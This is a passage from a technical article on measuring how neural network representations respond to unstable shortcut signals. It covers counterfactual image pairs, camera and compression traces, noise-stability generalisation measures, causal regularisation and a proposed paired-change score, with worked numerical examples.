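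The same-label test can also be the wrong one to use. Take 400 product reviews, half detailed and half brief, with books making up half of each group. Suppose all the book reviews are positive, all the others are negative, and readers vote every detailed review and every book review helpful. A model that predicts "helpful" from detail alone does so for half the positive reviews and half the negative ones, so it passes the outright test, which is the correct one here. But among the 300 reviews that readers found helpful, it predicts "helpful" for 100 of the 200 positive ones and all 100 negative ones. The same-label test would therefore reject the model, even though the model is right to ignore sentiment.

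Even the right condition can be too strict for $h$. A growing follicle may have two layers of cells or several, and those with more layers are probably larger. A representation that records the number of layers would then vary with size even among growing follicles. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, their method discards more information than it needs to if the signal and the useful part of the input are related in a way the graph omits.

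The choice between the two conditions affected results when Veitch and colleagues trained a language model on reviews with a penalty for violating one or the other. In one task, where the label affected the text, they had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial signal. Changing the signal altered as few as 1.4% of the answers with the same-label penalty, and at least 2.8% with the outright penalty. In a second task of this kind, with natural reviews, the outright penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

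Kaur and colleagues proved that no single condition is correct for every causal graph. They also trained networks to recognise toys in photographs where the lighting was correlated with the type of toy. Accuracy in a new environment was 72.7% when the penalty compared images regardless of label, 79.7% when it compared only images with the same label, and 85.4% when it compared only images with the same label and environment. The last penalty did best because each environment contained different toys, so the stable signals also varied between environments.

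Passing the correct test is still weak evidence of invariance. Suppose a network classifies 80% of images correctly on either of two backgrounds, but misclassifies different images on each. The distribution of its answers for each label doesn't depend on the background, yet changing the background could alter 40% of the answers. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that independence conditions alone put no limit on how often a yes-or-no answer changes. Measuring how much $h$ changes therefore requires changing the signal and comparing $h$ before and after.

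### Four ways to obtain the changes

If two versions of an input differ only in the unstable signal, we do not need to choose between the two conditions, but we can still use the graph to decide what should stay fixed. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Replacing only the positive adjectives tests the effect of tone alone, but rewriting the whole review in a gloomier tone might also remove detail that is useful in every environment.

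| Source of the change | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Several environments | Collecting data at each site | Many things change together, and some never change |
| Matched pairs | Recording every object twice | The members of a pair differ in more than one signal |
| Generated images | Computing time and checking | The generator leaves traces of its own |
| Standard transformations | Almost nothing | The change may destroy a stable signal |

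Data from several environments have the advantage that the changes really occurred. But two hospitals may differ in their scanners, patients and staff, so a difference in $h$ is hard to attribute to any one signal. If all the hospitals use the same brand of scanner, the traces it leaves will look stable. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) argues formally that a representation can have the same relationship to the label in every observed environment but a different one in a new environment.

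Matched pairs isolate the signal better. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone from 2018 or later and once with a digital camera from 2014 or earlier. They used the same angle, automatic exposure and no flash for both photos. The two devices still differ in lens, sensor and built-in processing, so the pairs show the effect of the type of camera and not of any one component. The method is also limited to things that someone can photograph twice.

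Image generators can produce pairs of images that would be impossible to photograph, with the same object against different backgrounds. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, used one program to find the object in each training image, a second to trace its outline and a third to paint a new background. They applied this to Waterbirds, a data set in which only 56 of the 1,074 waterbirds in the training images appear on land. For every bird, they made separate images with an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest as the background. They then pasted the original bird back in, blurred the edge, and discarded any image in which the first program could no longer find the bird.

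They used the new images to train a network to give the same bird similar representations on different backgrounds. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training and 89.6% for training on the new images without making the representations similar. Two earlier methods that generate no new backgrounds had already reached 92.3% and 92.4%, so generation added little on this data set. The method had a larger advantage on MetaShift, which shows cats and dogs in different settings, scoring 81.7% against 78.3% for the best alternative.

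Generated pairs have less obvious faults as well. Making four new versions of each photograph in a set of foxes and wolves would have brought the total to 10,030 images, but only 8,326 remained after the automatic checks. The missing images probably include many in which the animal was hard to see, and those are the cases where a network is most likely to use the background. A generator can also reproduce the correlations in its training data, and Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* that sampling more images from it preserves them. They deliberately varied backgrounds and viewpoints in the same way for every category, but could vary only some of the relevant signals. A useful control is to repaint the background with another of the same kind, such as replacing one lake with another. If $h$ changes as much as it does when a forest replaces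 the lake, it may be responding to the repainting.

Standard transformations, such as rotation or conversion to greyscale, take one line of code and work on any image, but they may change the right answer. A half-turn makes a 6 into a 9, so a network that reads digits should represent the two images differently. The same turn leaves a 0 or an 8 as the same digit, and a 6 turned by a few degrees is still recognisable. Greyscale is a reasonable test for a network that recognises bicycles, but not for one that identifies blond hair. In one of Delzer and Bender's data sets, the label is the brightness of a small square and the unstable signal is the brightness of its background, so brightening the whole image would change both. A simple safeguard is to have people label a sample of transformed inputs without seeing the originals, and to drop the transformation for any class where their labels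 change.

### Traces of the camera

A list made by looking at images will miss signals that people can't see. Ramos and colleagues tested 47 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector. They trained a probe on each encoder's output to identify how the image had been taken or processed. With the best encoders trained on captioned images, the probe identified the level of JPEG compression more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among the six levels. The probe could also have identified the camera from the subject, since people may photograph birds with particular lenses, so the researchers covered the central 95% of each image. With some encoders, the probe still identified the manufacturer, out of nine, more than 30% of the time.

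In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) suspected that encoders learn these traces because they help to predict the training labels. Among 40 million captioned web images with camera data, for example, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test this, they assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and trained networks on different copies of the dataset. The proportion of images with their class's setting varied between copies, and the remaining images had random settings.

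When the settings were entirely random, a probe could barely identify them from $h$. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, the probe improved and compression had more influence on which images the networks treated as similar. When the link was strong, accuracy fell on the ordinary test images but rose on test images with the same link, so networks that used the shortcut would have scored higher on a conventional test. The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to the classes.

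The choice of layer also mattered. After the second of five blocks of layers, a probe could identify the compression and resizing well in every network they examined. In deeper layers, the probe's accuracy declined in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept improving in the one trained with a strong link, so measuring only an early layer would have missed this difference.

Stojnić and colleagues then tried two remedies on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. The first blurred training images, altered their colours and turned some grey. The second added a layer after training that made JPEG settings hard for a probe to identify. "Distraction" in the table is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between two tests. The images that don't match the test image in content share its compression or camera type in one test but not in the other.

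| | Ordinary training | Altered images | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, JPEG (chance 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Probe accuracy, manufacturer (chance 11%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Training with altered images also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0% and lowered it on ordinary images by about one percentage point. This somewhat supports the idea that ignoring an unstable signal helps in new environments, although blurring and colour changes affect much more than camera traces. The added layer helped many encoders, especially the most sensitive, on such tests, but it sometimes harmed those that were already less sensitive.

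In the same study, networks trained entirely on Stable Diffusion images were about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on photographs, even though the generated images were all saved with the same JPEG settings. The generator had apparently learned to reproduce the traces of compression and resizing in photographs along with their subjects.

### Shortcuts that nobody listed

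Delzer and Bender tested whether software could find shortcuts without being given a list of them. They used five image data sets with known shortcuts and made two versions of four of them, which gave nine tests. Each version had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the more extreme versions, 98% of the images in each class followed the shortcut, which left eight exceptions per class for training and two for validation. One network was trained to detect cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides had different colour casts. It scored 99.0% on the validation images but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each combination of hospital and diagnosis.

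The software, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), maps what influenced the network's answer for each image and groups similar maps, so a person can inspect the groups for suspicious strategies. It identified the exceptions almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. In four of the nine tests, including both tests in which the shortcut was a person's gender, its groupings were too poor to use. It also found shortcuts the researchers had not intended. For example, some images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and by chance all the images with the bar showed healthy tissue.

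Delzer and Bender then compared five ways of correcting the networks. The most successful, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters an image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true label has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. It had the best average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests, and in one of them raised it from 51.1% to 94.5%. However, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, and such data would not normally be available.

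Other methods needed to know which images followed the shortcut, and errors in this information could reduce accuracy. One raised average group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% when given the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% when given SpRAy's groups. Choosing the best settings was also unreliable, because when a group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

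No procedure guarantees a complete list of unstable signals, but an omission weakens a good score much more than a bad one. If replacing only the background changes a network's answers, the network relies on the background, even if the list omits other signals. If $h$ barely changes, the result shows robustness only to the signals tested, over the range and kinds of input used. A report of the score should therefore state all three, along with the layer and the source of the changes.

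A researcher can test whether a good score applies to unmeasured signals by leaving some of the listed signals out of the score. For example, they could rank networks by their response to JPEG compression and check whether the ranking holds for the smartphone and camera pairs. Stojnić and colleagues' results suggest that it might, since reducing sensitivity to compression also reduced sensitivity to cameras. However, they note that earlier work on other shortcuts found the opposite, with networks relying more on one shortcut after training had suppressed another. A low response to compression therefore doesn't justify expecting a low response to backgrounds.

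## Measuring robustness to noise, and what it leaves out

Random noise is the easiest change to test, because anyone with a trained network can add it in a few lines of code, without a causal graph, a second photograph or a list of unstable signals. The theory of what robustness to noise implies is also well developed, but it mostly concerns the generalisation gap, and a network can be very robust to noise while relying on a shortcut.

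### Adding noise to a layer

The experimenter computes one layer's activations $a$ for an input, adds a random vector whose length is a fixed fraction of the length of $a$, runs the rest of the network, and records how much each later layer's activations change relative to their original values. This is repeated for many inputs. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) tested VGG-19, an image classifier they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added Gaussian noise with 10% of the length of the activations, and its effect shrank rapidly as it passed through the higher layers.

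Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, turned this into a score for each layer. If the layer below has $d$ activations, they compute

$$a' = a + \sqrt{\frac{\nu}{d}}\,\lVert a\rVert\,Y, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\nu}\,\frac{\lVert z'-z\rVert^2}{\lVert z\rVert^2}.$$

Here $Y$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers, and $z$ and $z'$ are the next layer's values without and with the noise. Setting $\nu = 0.01$ gives noise of about 10%. If $\beta$ is 1, the layer passes the noise on at the same relative size, and if $\beta$ is below 1, the layer shrinks it. Morwani and colleagues call $\beta$ "noise stability", although a stable layer has a low value. To score a whole network, they average either $\beta$ or its logarithm over all layers and inputs. Using the logarithm stops one very unstable layer from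 dominating the score.

An example with 100 dimensions shows how a layer can shrink noise. A linear layer stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Suppose one singular value is 10 and the other 99 are 1. Noise with 10% of the length of $a$ spreads evenly over the 100 directions, so its variance in each is $0.0001\lVert a\rVert^2$. After the layer, its expected squared length is

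$$0.0001\,(10^2 + 99 \times 1^2)\,\lVert a\rVert^2 = 0.0199\,\lVert a\rVert^2,$$

which corresponds to a length of about $0.14\lVert a\rVert$. If the signal lies in the strong direction, the layer makes it ten times longer, and the noise is only 1.4% of the output. If the signal lies in a weak direction, its length stays the same and the noise is 14% of the output. The values of $\beta$ are 0.02 and 1.99.

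A layer can therefore become robust to noise by aligning its strong directions with the signals in the training data. The calculation is the same whether those signals are stable or unstable.

The scaling can also be misleading. Suppose each of 100 activations averages 10 and varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5. The vector's length is about 100, so 10% noise has a standard deviation of about 1 in each activation, twice the variation that distinguishes one input from another. A large constant in the later layer instead makes every relative change look small. Subtracting each activation's average before computing the lengths solves both problems.

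### From stability to the generalisation gap

Arora and colleagues used stability to explain why networks with far more parameters than training examples can still do well on new data. They argue that a network that tolerates noise also tolerates rough approximations of its weights, so a much simpler network can perform almost as well.

In the example above, the layer has 10,000 weights. If all the signals lie in the strong direction, a layer that keeps only that direction would give the same output and take about 200 numbers to store. If some signals lay in weak directions, this replacement would erase them. Arora and colleagues instead compress each layer by storing how strongly its weights match each of a set of random matrices. The resulting error behaves like Gaussian noise, so the later layers shrink it.

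A simple network is less likely to fit the training data by luck. If a compressed network $g$ has $q$ parameters that can each take $r$ values, there are only $r^q$ such networks. With enough training examples, it is unlikely that any of them does much better on those examples than on new ones. For $m$ examples, this gives

$$L_0(g) \le \hat L_\gamma(f) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{m}}\right).$$

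The left side is the error rate of $g$ on new data. The first term on the right is the share of training examples on which the original network $f$ does not score the correct label above every other label by a margin of more than $\gamma$.

This result covers only the compressed network, but Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2021) proved similar bounds for the original network in *Compression Implies Generalization*. Arora and colleagues' bound is also too large to guarantee any particular accuracy. By a rough count that ignores constants, they found that the twelfth layer of VGG-19 needed about 23,000 parameters instead of 2.4 million, but the sixth needed 3.5 million, more than it had. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the last term of the bound would be greater than 1, the highest possible error rate.

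The bound may still be useful for comparing networks. Arora and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with randomly shuffled labels. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but on held-out images the first scored 77.2% and the second 9.9%, about the same as guessing. The first network's layers were more stable. This is good evidence that stability can distinguish learning from memorising, at least in an extreme case.

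The argument assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so the bound can't reveal a shortcut that works throughout that source.

### The 2020 competition

*Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021) reports on a 2020 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which researchers tried to predict which networks would generalise well. Entrants received trained image classifiers and their training data, and had to design a measure that ranked the networks by generalisation gap. The networks differed in features such as depth and learning rate, but nearly all had close to perfect training accuracy. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that ranking them by gap was therefore equivalent to ranking them by test accuracy.

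The score was how much information a measure gave about the generalisation gap beyond what the training settings gave. Morwani and colleagues came fifth. Their best entry, the average logarithm of $\beta$, scored between 7.8 and 9.6 on three of the four final tasks but only 0.7 on the other. It also did poorly on the four earlier tasks, averaging about 2.

The winning entry, from *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020), used a different kind of perturbation. It averaged pairs of training images with the same label and checked whether the network still gave that label. It combined the result with a measure of how tightly the representations of each class cluster.

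Schiff, Quanz and colleagues later improved on this in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* by mixing images in many proportions. Suppose two networks drop from 100% to 60% accuracy, one when mixing reaches a fifth of its maximum and the other when it reaches four fifths. Testing only at the maximum can't distinguish them. The paper's Gi-score adds up the accuracy lost as mixing increases, counting early losses more heavily, and is 0.256 for the first network and 0.016 for the second. A lower score means greater robustness.

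| Measure | Average over the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, average log of $\beta$ (Morwani and colleagues) | 4.3 |
| Mixing images of the same class, one proportion | 17.5 |
| Mixing images of the same class, Gi-score | 21.4 |
| Mixing first-layer activations of the same class, Gi-score | 8.3 |
| Competition winner | 21.4 |
| Best combined measure of Schiff and colleagues | 23.6 |

Schiff and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise, but mixing predicted the gap best. A likely reason is that the average of two cat photographs differs from each of them in ways that real cat photographs differ, while Gaussian noise mostly changes an image in ways that photographs do not vary. Mixing images also worked much better on average than mixing first-layer activations, although it was worse on three of the eight tasks when the mixed images came from different classes. The competition therefore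 gives only modest support to the idea that the stability of hidden representations predicts even the generalisation gap, and it did not test accuracy under a shift.

### Agreement between halves of a representation

Some newer measures of stability add no noise. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) randomly splits a layer's activations into two halves and uses each half to compute the distance between every pair of inputs. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over 30 random splits. It is close to 1 when the inputs that are similar in one half are also similar in the other.

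Raju measured 170 pretrained vision models on six data sets. DINOv2, which performs well on many tasks it was not trained for, was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of the six, so this kind of stability is not necessary for good performance on new tasks. Other models combined high stability with good performance on new tasks.

The score also depends on how a network arranges its activations. Rotating a representation leaves the distances between complete vectors unchanged, and the next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's answers need not change. But in one of Raju's tests, a rotation reduced the score from 0.903 to almost zero. Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem, because it is equally strong in every direction before and after a rotation. Raju recommends the score for the narrower purpose of checking whether an analysis of some of the activations would give the same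 result with others.

### Noise in inputs, activations and parameters

Researchers can add noise to a network's inputs, its activations or its weights, and these tests measure different things. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the difference exactly for networks with two linear layers, $h = W_1x$ and $\hat y = W_2h$. They considered all the networks with the smallest possible training error. Input noise with variance $\sigma^2$ increases the expected error in proportion to

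$$\sigma^2\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Only the product of the two weight matrices matters. As in the argument of Bing and colleagues, the first layer can therefore transform $h$ in any invertible way and the second can undo it, which leaves the robustness to input noise exactly the same.

Suppose the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with variance 1, and the task is to report $x_1$. Network A has the hidden representation $(x_1, 0)$ and network B has $(x_1, 100x_2)$. Both output the first coordinate, so both are always right when there is no noise.

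| Where the noise goes | Added squared error, A | Added squared error, B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, variance 0.01 each | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Activations, 10% of their typical length | 0.005 | 50 |
| Final weights, variance 0.01 each | 0.01 | 100 |

Input noise can't distinguish the two networks, even if we measure the change in $h$ instead of the answer, because $h$ moves by 10% of its typical length in both. Yet B's representation consists almost entirely of an irrelevant input. Noise in the activations or the final weights reveals this, because B multiplies the large irrelevant number by a weight of zero, and any error in that weight makes the number affect the answer.

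Braun and colleagues proved that the networks most robust to noise in their weights have a representation that the training data determine completely, apart from rotations and reflections. They found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rescaled some hidden units, duplicated some and added useless ones, without changing the networks' answers. The altered networks were no more sensitive to input noise, but they lost accuracy faster when the weights were noisy. In another experiment, they rearranged the hidden activations of 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set.

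They also proved that, in the linear case, low error on a second data set doesn't determine $h$ either, whether or not that data set comes from the same source. A steady representation is therefore not necessary for generalisation. It could still correlate with generalisation among the networks people train in practice, because the proof covers every network that fits the data, including many that ordinary training would be unlikely to find. For example, training from small initial weights tends to produce representations that reflect the task.

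### Noise that is independent of the label

There is also a theory of how noise can make a representation ignore irrelevant parts of the input. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance $n$ as anything that affects the input $x$ but is independent of the label $y$. They measure dependence with mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which is how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, usually in bits. They call $h$ sufficient if it keeps all the input's information about the label, so that $I(h;y) = I(x;y)$. For any sufficient $h$, they proved that

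$$I(h;n) \le I(h;x) - I(x;y).$$

The proof is short. Since $h$ receives information about $y$ and $n$ only through $x$,

$$I(h;x) \ge I(h;n) + I(h;y \mid n).$$

Because $n$ is independent of $y$, knowing $n$ can't reduce the information $h$ gives about $y$, so the last term is at least $I(h;y)$, which equals $I(x;y)$. Rearranging gives the bound. If the label takes 1 bit and $h$ holds 3 bits about the input, at most 2 can be about nuisances. Noise between layers lowers $I(h;x)$, so if $h$ still predicts the label as well as before, the noise also lowers the limit on nuisance information.

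An unstable signal is not a nuisance in this sense, because it predicts the label in training. Suppose the background matches the label in every training image, and $h$ records only the background. Then $h$ is sufficient, and both $I(h;x)$ and $I(x;y)$ are 1 bit. The bound correctly implies that $h$ contains no information about any nuisance, even though all it contains is the shortcut. Compressing $h$ further would not help, so a training method that relies on compression needs another way to discourage shortcuts.

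When Achille and Soatto mention spurious correlations, they mean those that arise by chance between a nuisance and the label in a finite training set. If a coin toss determined the background of each photograph, the background would match the label slightly more than half the time in some samples. More data would remove that correlation, but not one that exists throughout the source of the data, such as the tendency of waterbirds to appear in front of water.

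### A shortcut that noise barely affects

A noise test can rank two networks badly, as in the following small example. Each input contains two numbers, a stable cue and a shortcut, and the label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The stable cue is $+1$ or $-1$ and has the same sign as the label 75% of the time in every environment. The shortcut is $+3$ or $-3$ and has the same sign as the label 95% of the time in training. One network answers with the sign of the stable cue and the other with the sign of the shortcut.

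Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both numbers. It reverses the sign of the stable cue whenever the noise exceeds 1 in the opposite direction, which happens 15.9% of the time. To reverse the shortcut, it has to exceed 3, which happens 0.13% of the time. Then move to an environment where the shortcut agrees with the label only 5% of the time:

| | Network using the stable cue | Network using the shortcut |
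|---|---|---|
| Answers that noise changes | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| Training environment, no noise | 75% | 95% |
| Training environment, with noise | 67% | 95% |
| New environment, no noise | 75% | 5% |

The shortcut network does better on every comparison possible with data from the training environment, and noise is more than a hundred times less likely to change its answers. In the new environment, it is wrong 95% of the time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formally defines spurious features without limiting how large or clear they can be.

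Noise does help when the shortcut is the fainter signal. If we swap the sizes of the two signals and use noise with a standard deviation of 2, the shortcut predicts the label 67% of the time and the stable cue 72%, so training with that noise would favour the stable cue. With a standard deviation of 1, the shortcut would still predict the label better, at 81% to 75%. The materials scientists' network relied partly on pixel noise, and a robustness test may have exposed this because the pixel noise was a faint shortcut, unlike a forest behind a bird.

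Experiments on training with perturbations also give mixed results. *Noise Injection* (2025) compares classifiers trained on limited data with and without noise, and scores them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In one run, noise raised the average out-of-distribution (OOD) score from 0.721 to 0.768. In another, it narrowed the gap between in-distribution and OOD scores from 0.233 to 0.077, but about two thirds of that came from a fall in the in-distribution score, from 0.895 to 0.790. The OOD score rose from 0.661 to 0.713, which is within the variation between repeated trials.

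Adversarial training uses small perturbations chosen to cause errors, so it is a stricter test than random noise. Earlier work found that such training can reduce accuracy under a distribution shift, but *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies exceptions when the perturbations are small. The effect therefore probably depends on their size as well as on the data.

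Using a causal structure doesn't guarantee robustness to noise, either. In *Towards Understanding When Causal Structure Improves Robustness*, Benhamza, Clausel and Tami compared ordinary image generators with versions whose internal variables influence one another along the arrows of a causal graph. A disturbance can spread along these arrows. For example, if one variable affects three others with a weight of 1, changing it by 1 changes all four by 1, which is a Euclidean distance of 2 instead of 1. Benhamza and colleagues found that whether the causal version was more robust depended mainly on its graph.

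### When confounding behaves like noise

The best theoretical case for a link between noise and causes comes from Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*. Janzing considers a linear model, $Y = Xa + E$, in which $a$ contains the causal effects of the inputs and $E$ is everything else that affects $Y$. Least squares can miss $a$ for two reasons. With few examples, $E$ happens to correlate with $X$ by chance. With a hidden common cause, $E$ correlates with $X$ however many examples there are. In both cases, the fitted weights are

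$$\tilde a = a + \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}\Sigma_{XE},$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ contains the covariances of the inputs and $\Sigma_{XE}$ their covariances with $E$. Janzing describes a model of hidden causes in which the second term has exactly the same distribution whether it comes from chance or from confounding. A method that reduces one kind of error will then reduce the other.

One such method is ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert a\rVert^2$ to the average squared error and so favours small weights. Braun and colleagues' formula for input noise implies that training a linear model on inputs with added noise of variance $\lambda$ has the same effect on average. In this setting, training for robustness to noise can therefore bring a model closer to the true causal effects, even with unlimited data.

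The key assumption is that the hidden causes are numerous and affect $Y$ in a random combination that has nothing to do with the causal effects. In many dimensions, two unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so adding the confounding to $a$ nearly always makes it longer, and shrinking the result is a move in the right direction. Janzing also proved a bound for non-linear models. With high probability, the error under interventions exceeds the ordinary error by at most an amount proportional to

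$$\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{corr}}+1}{\ell}},$$

where $\ell$ is the number of independent hidden sources and $d_{\text{corr}}$ measures how many different patterns of correlation with them the model class can express. With 1,000 sources and a $d_{\text{corr}}$ of 9, this factor is 0.1. With 10 sources it is 1. Nobody can observe these numbers in practice, and Janzing describes the bound as mainly a source of qualitative insight.

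Validation data from the same source can't show how much to shrink the weights, because the confounding is present there too. In simulations with 30 inputs, 1,000 examples and a hidden common cause, Janzing counted a method as successful if its weights were clearly closer to the causal ones than both the least-squares weights and all-zero weights were. Ridge regression tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data for testing, succeeded in 8% of cases. A version that estimated the strength of the confounding succeeded in 69%. Janzing also tested the second version on an optical device in which a laptop screen showed a tiny webcam image and a sensor in front of the screen measured the light. The hidden common cause was a random voltage that controlled two lights, one in front of the webcam and one in front of the sensor. The method improved the estimates substantially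 in three of the nine cases with room for improvement and made none worse.

Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions, and later work shows why. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, proved that when the causal and confounding effects are unrelated, learning causes does require stronger regularisation than ordinary prediction. Without that assumption, it can require less, or the observational data can be actively misleading. Take a single input with variance 1 and a least-squares weight of 1. Ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ halves the weight. The table gives the avoidable squared error when someone sets the input by intervention:

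| True causal weight | Least-squares weight, 1 | Ridge weight, ½ | No weight, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.25 | 4 |
| −½ | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the second row, confounding makes a strong causal effect look weaker than it is, and shrinking the weight increases the error. In the third row, confounding reverses the apparent direction of the effect, and ignoring the input is the best of the three choices.

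A typical shortcut also breaks Janzing's assumption about the number of hidden causes. The hospital that took an image, or the habitat in a bird photo, is one strong source, not a random mixture of a thousand weak ones. A large shortcut needs only a small weight, so a penalty on large weights hardly discourages it. For example, if we fit a linear model to the two cues above with ordinary least squares, the shortcut contributes 7.1 times as much to the answer as the stable cue. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the training inputs makes the model less sensitive to noise but raises that ratio to 10.5.

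## Measuring the response to an unstable signal

Random noise rarely disturbs a large, clear shortcut, so a noise test can't show whether a network relies on one. A more direct test is to change the shortcut, leave the rest of the input alone, and measure how far the hidden representation moves. The test needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the shortcut, such as the same bird on two backgrounds.

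### The paired-change score

Write the input as $(s, u)$, where $u$ is the signal to test and $s$ is everything else. Draw a new value $u'$ at random from the values the signal takes in the data, compute $h$ for both versions, and repeat for many inputs. The paired-change score is

$$C_u = \frac{E\,\lVert \phi(s,u') - \phi(s,u) \rVert^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the total variance of the representation, the sum of the variances of its activations. Twice the total variance is also the average squared distance between the representations of two unrelated inputs. The score therefore compares changing one signal with replacing the whole input. It is 0 if $h$ doesn't respond to the signal, and 1 if changing the signal moves $h$ as far as replacing everything.

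In the harvest example, rainfall $X_1$ was the stable signal, with variance 1. The mill's intake $X_2$ was the unstable one, with variance 3 and a covariance of 1 with rainfall. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, $h = X_1$. Resampling $X_2$ doesn't change $h$, so the score for the mill's intake is 0. The mean squared difference between two independent draws of $X_1$ is 2. Dividing this by twice the variance of $h$, which is also 2, gives a score of 1 for rainfall.

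Suppose $h = (X_1 + X_2)/2$, the formula that least squares gave. Its variance is $\tfrac14(1 + 3 + 2) = 1.5$. The mean squared difference between two independent draws of $X_2$ is 6, and $h$ moves by half the difference, so its mean squared movement is $6/4 = 1.5$. The score is $1.5/3 = 0.5$. For rainfall, the mean squared movement is $2/4 = 0.5$ and the score is $0.5/3$, or about 0.17.

| Hidden unit | Score when $X_2$ (unstable) changes | Score when $X_1$ (stable) changes |
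|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| $X_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| The day of the week | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows why a report needs both scores. A unit that records the day of the week doesn't respond to the mill, but it doesn't respond to the rain either. (A constant unit has no score, because its variance is zero.) A low score for the unstable signal is a good sign only with a high score for the stable one. Even then, we have to check that $h$ still predicts the label. For example, $h = |X_1|$ scores 0 for the unstable signal and 1 for the stable one, but it can't distinguish a wet year from a dry one.

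The two scores don't have to add up to 1. For $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ they add up to 0.67, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the correlation between rainfall and intake. A score can also exceed 1. The unit $X_2 - X_1$ has a variance of only 2 because the correlated parts of the two signals cancel, so resampling $X_2$ gives a score of $6/4 = 1.5$.

### How to draw the new value

These figures assume that the new intake is drawn independently of the year's rainfall. Drawing it from years with the same rainfall instead would avoid unusual combinations. If the variables are normally distributed, the scores for $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ then fall to 0.33 for the mill and 0.11 for rainfall. The independent draw is usually better, because the concern is what happens in environments that break the correlation. Two networks' scores are comparable only if they come from the same method.

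Sorting existing data by the signal isn't enough, because the groups may also differ in other ways, as with the alloy's bright and dark images. But *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) shows how to estimate the effect of an intervention without making new inputs, if the data are labelled with all the relevant signals and these signals don't cause one another. The method compares inputs that match on the other signals, then averages the differences over all combinations of those signals, weighted by how common they are. This works only if the data contain enough examples of the rare combinations.

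The score also depends on how much the signal is changed. If the background is land or water with equal probability, drawing it at random leaves it unchanged in half the pairs, so always swapping it gives the same network twice the score. A report should therefore state which procedure it used.

### Layers, distances and inputs

If $h$ doesn't change, nothing after it can change either. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, point out that the output can stay the same even when $h$ changes, because later layers can cancel the change. In their example, a network averages two numbers, so swapping them doesn't affect its answer. The first layer doubles the first number, and the second layer turns the result $(a, b)$ into $(a + 2b)/4$. The input $(1, 3)$ has the hidden representation $(2, 3)$, and the swapped input $(3, 1)$ has $(6, 1)$, but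 the answer is 2 for both.

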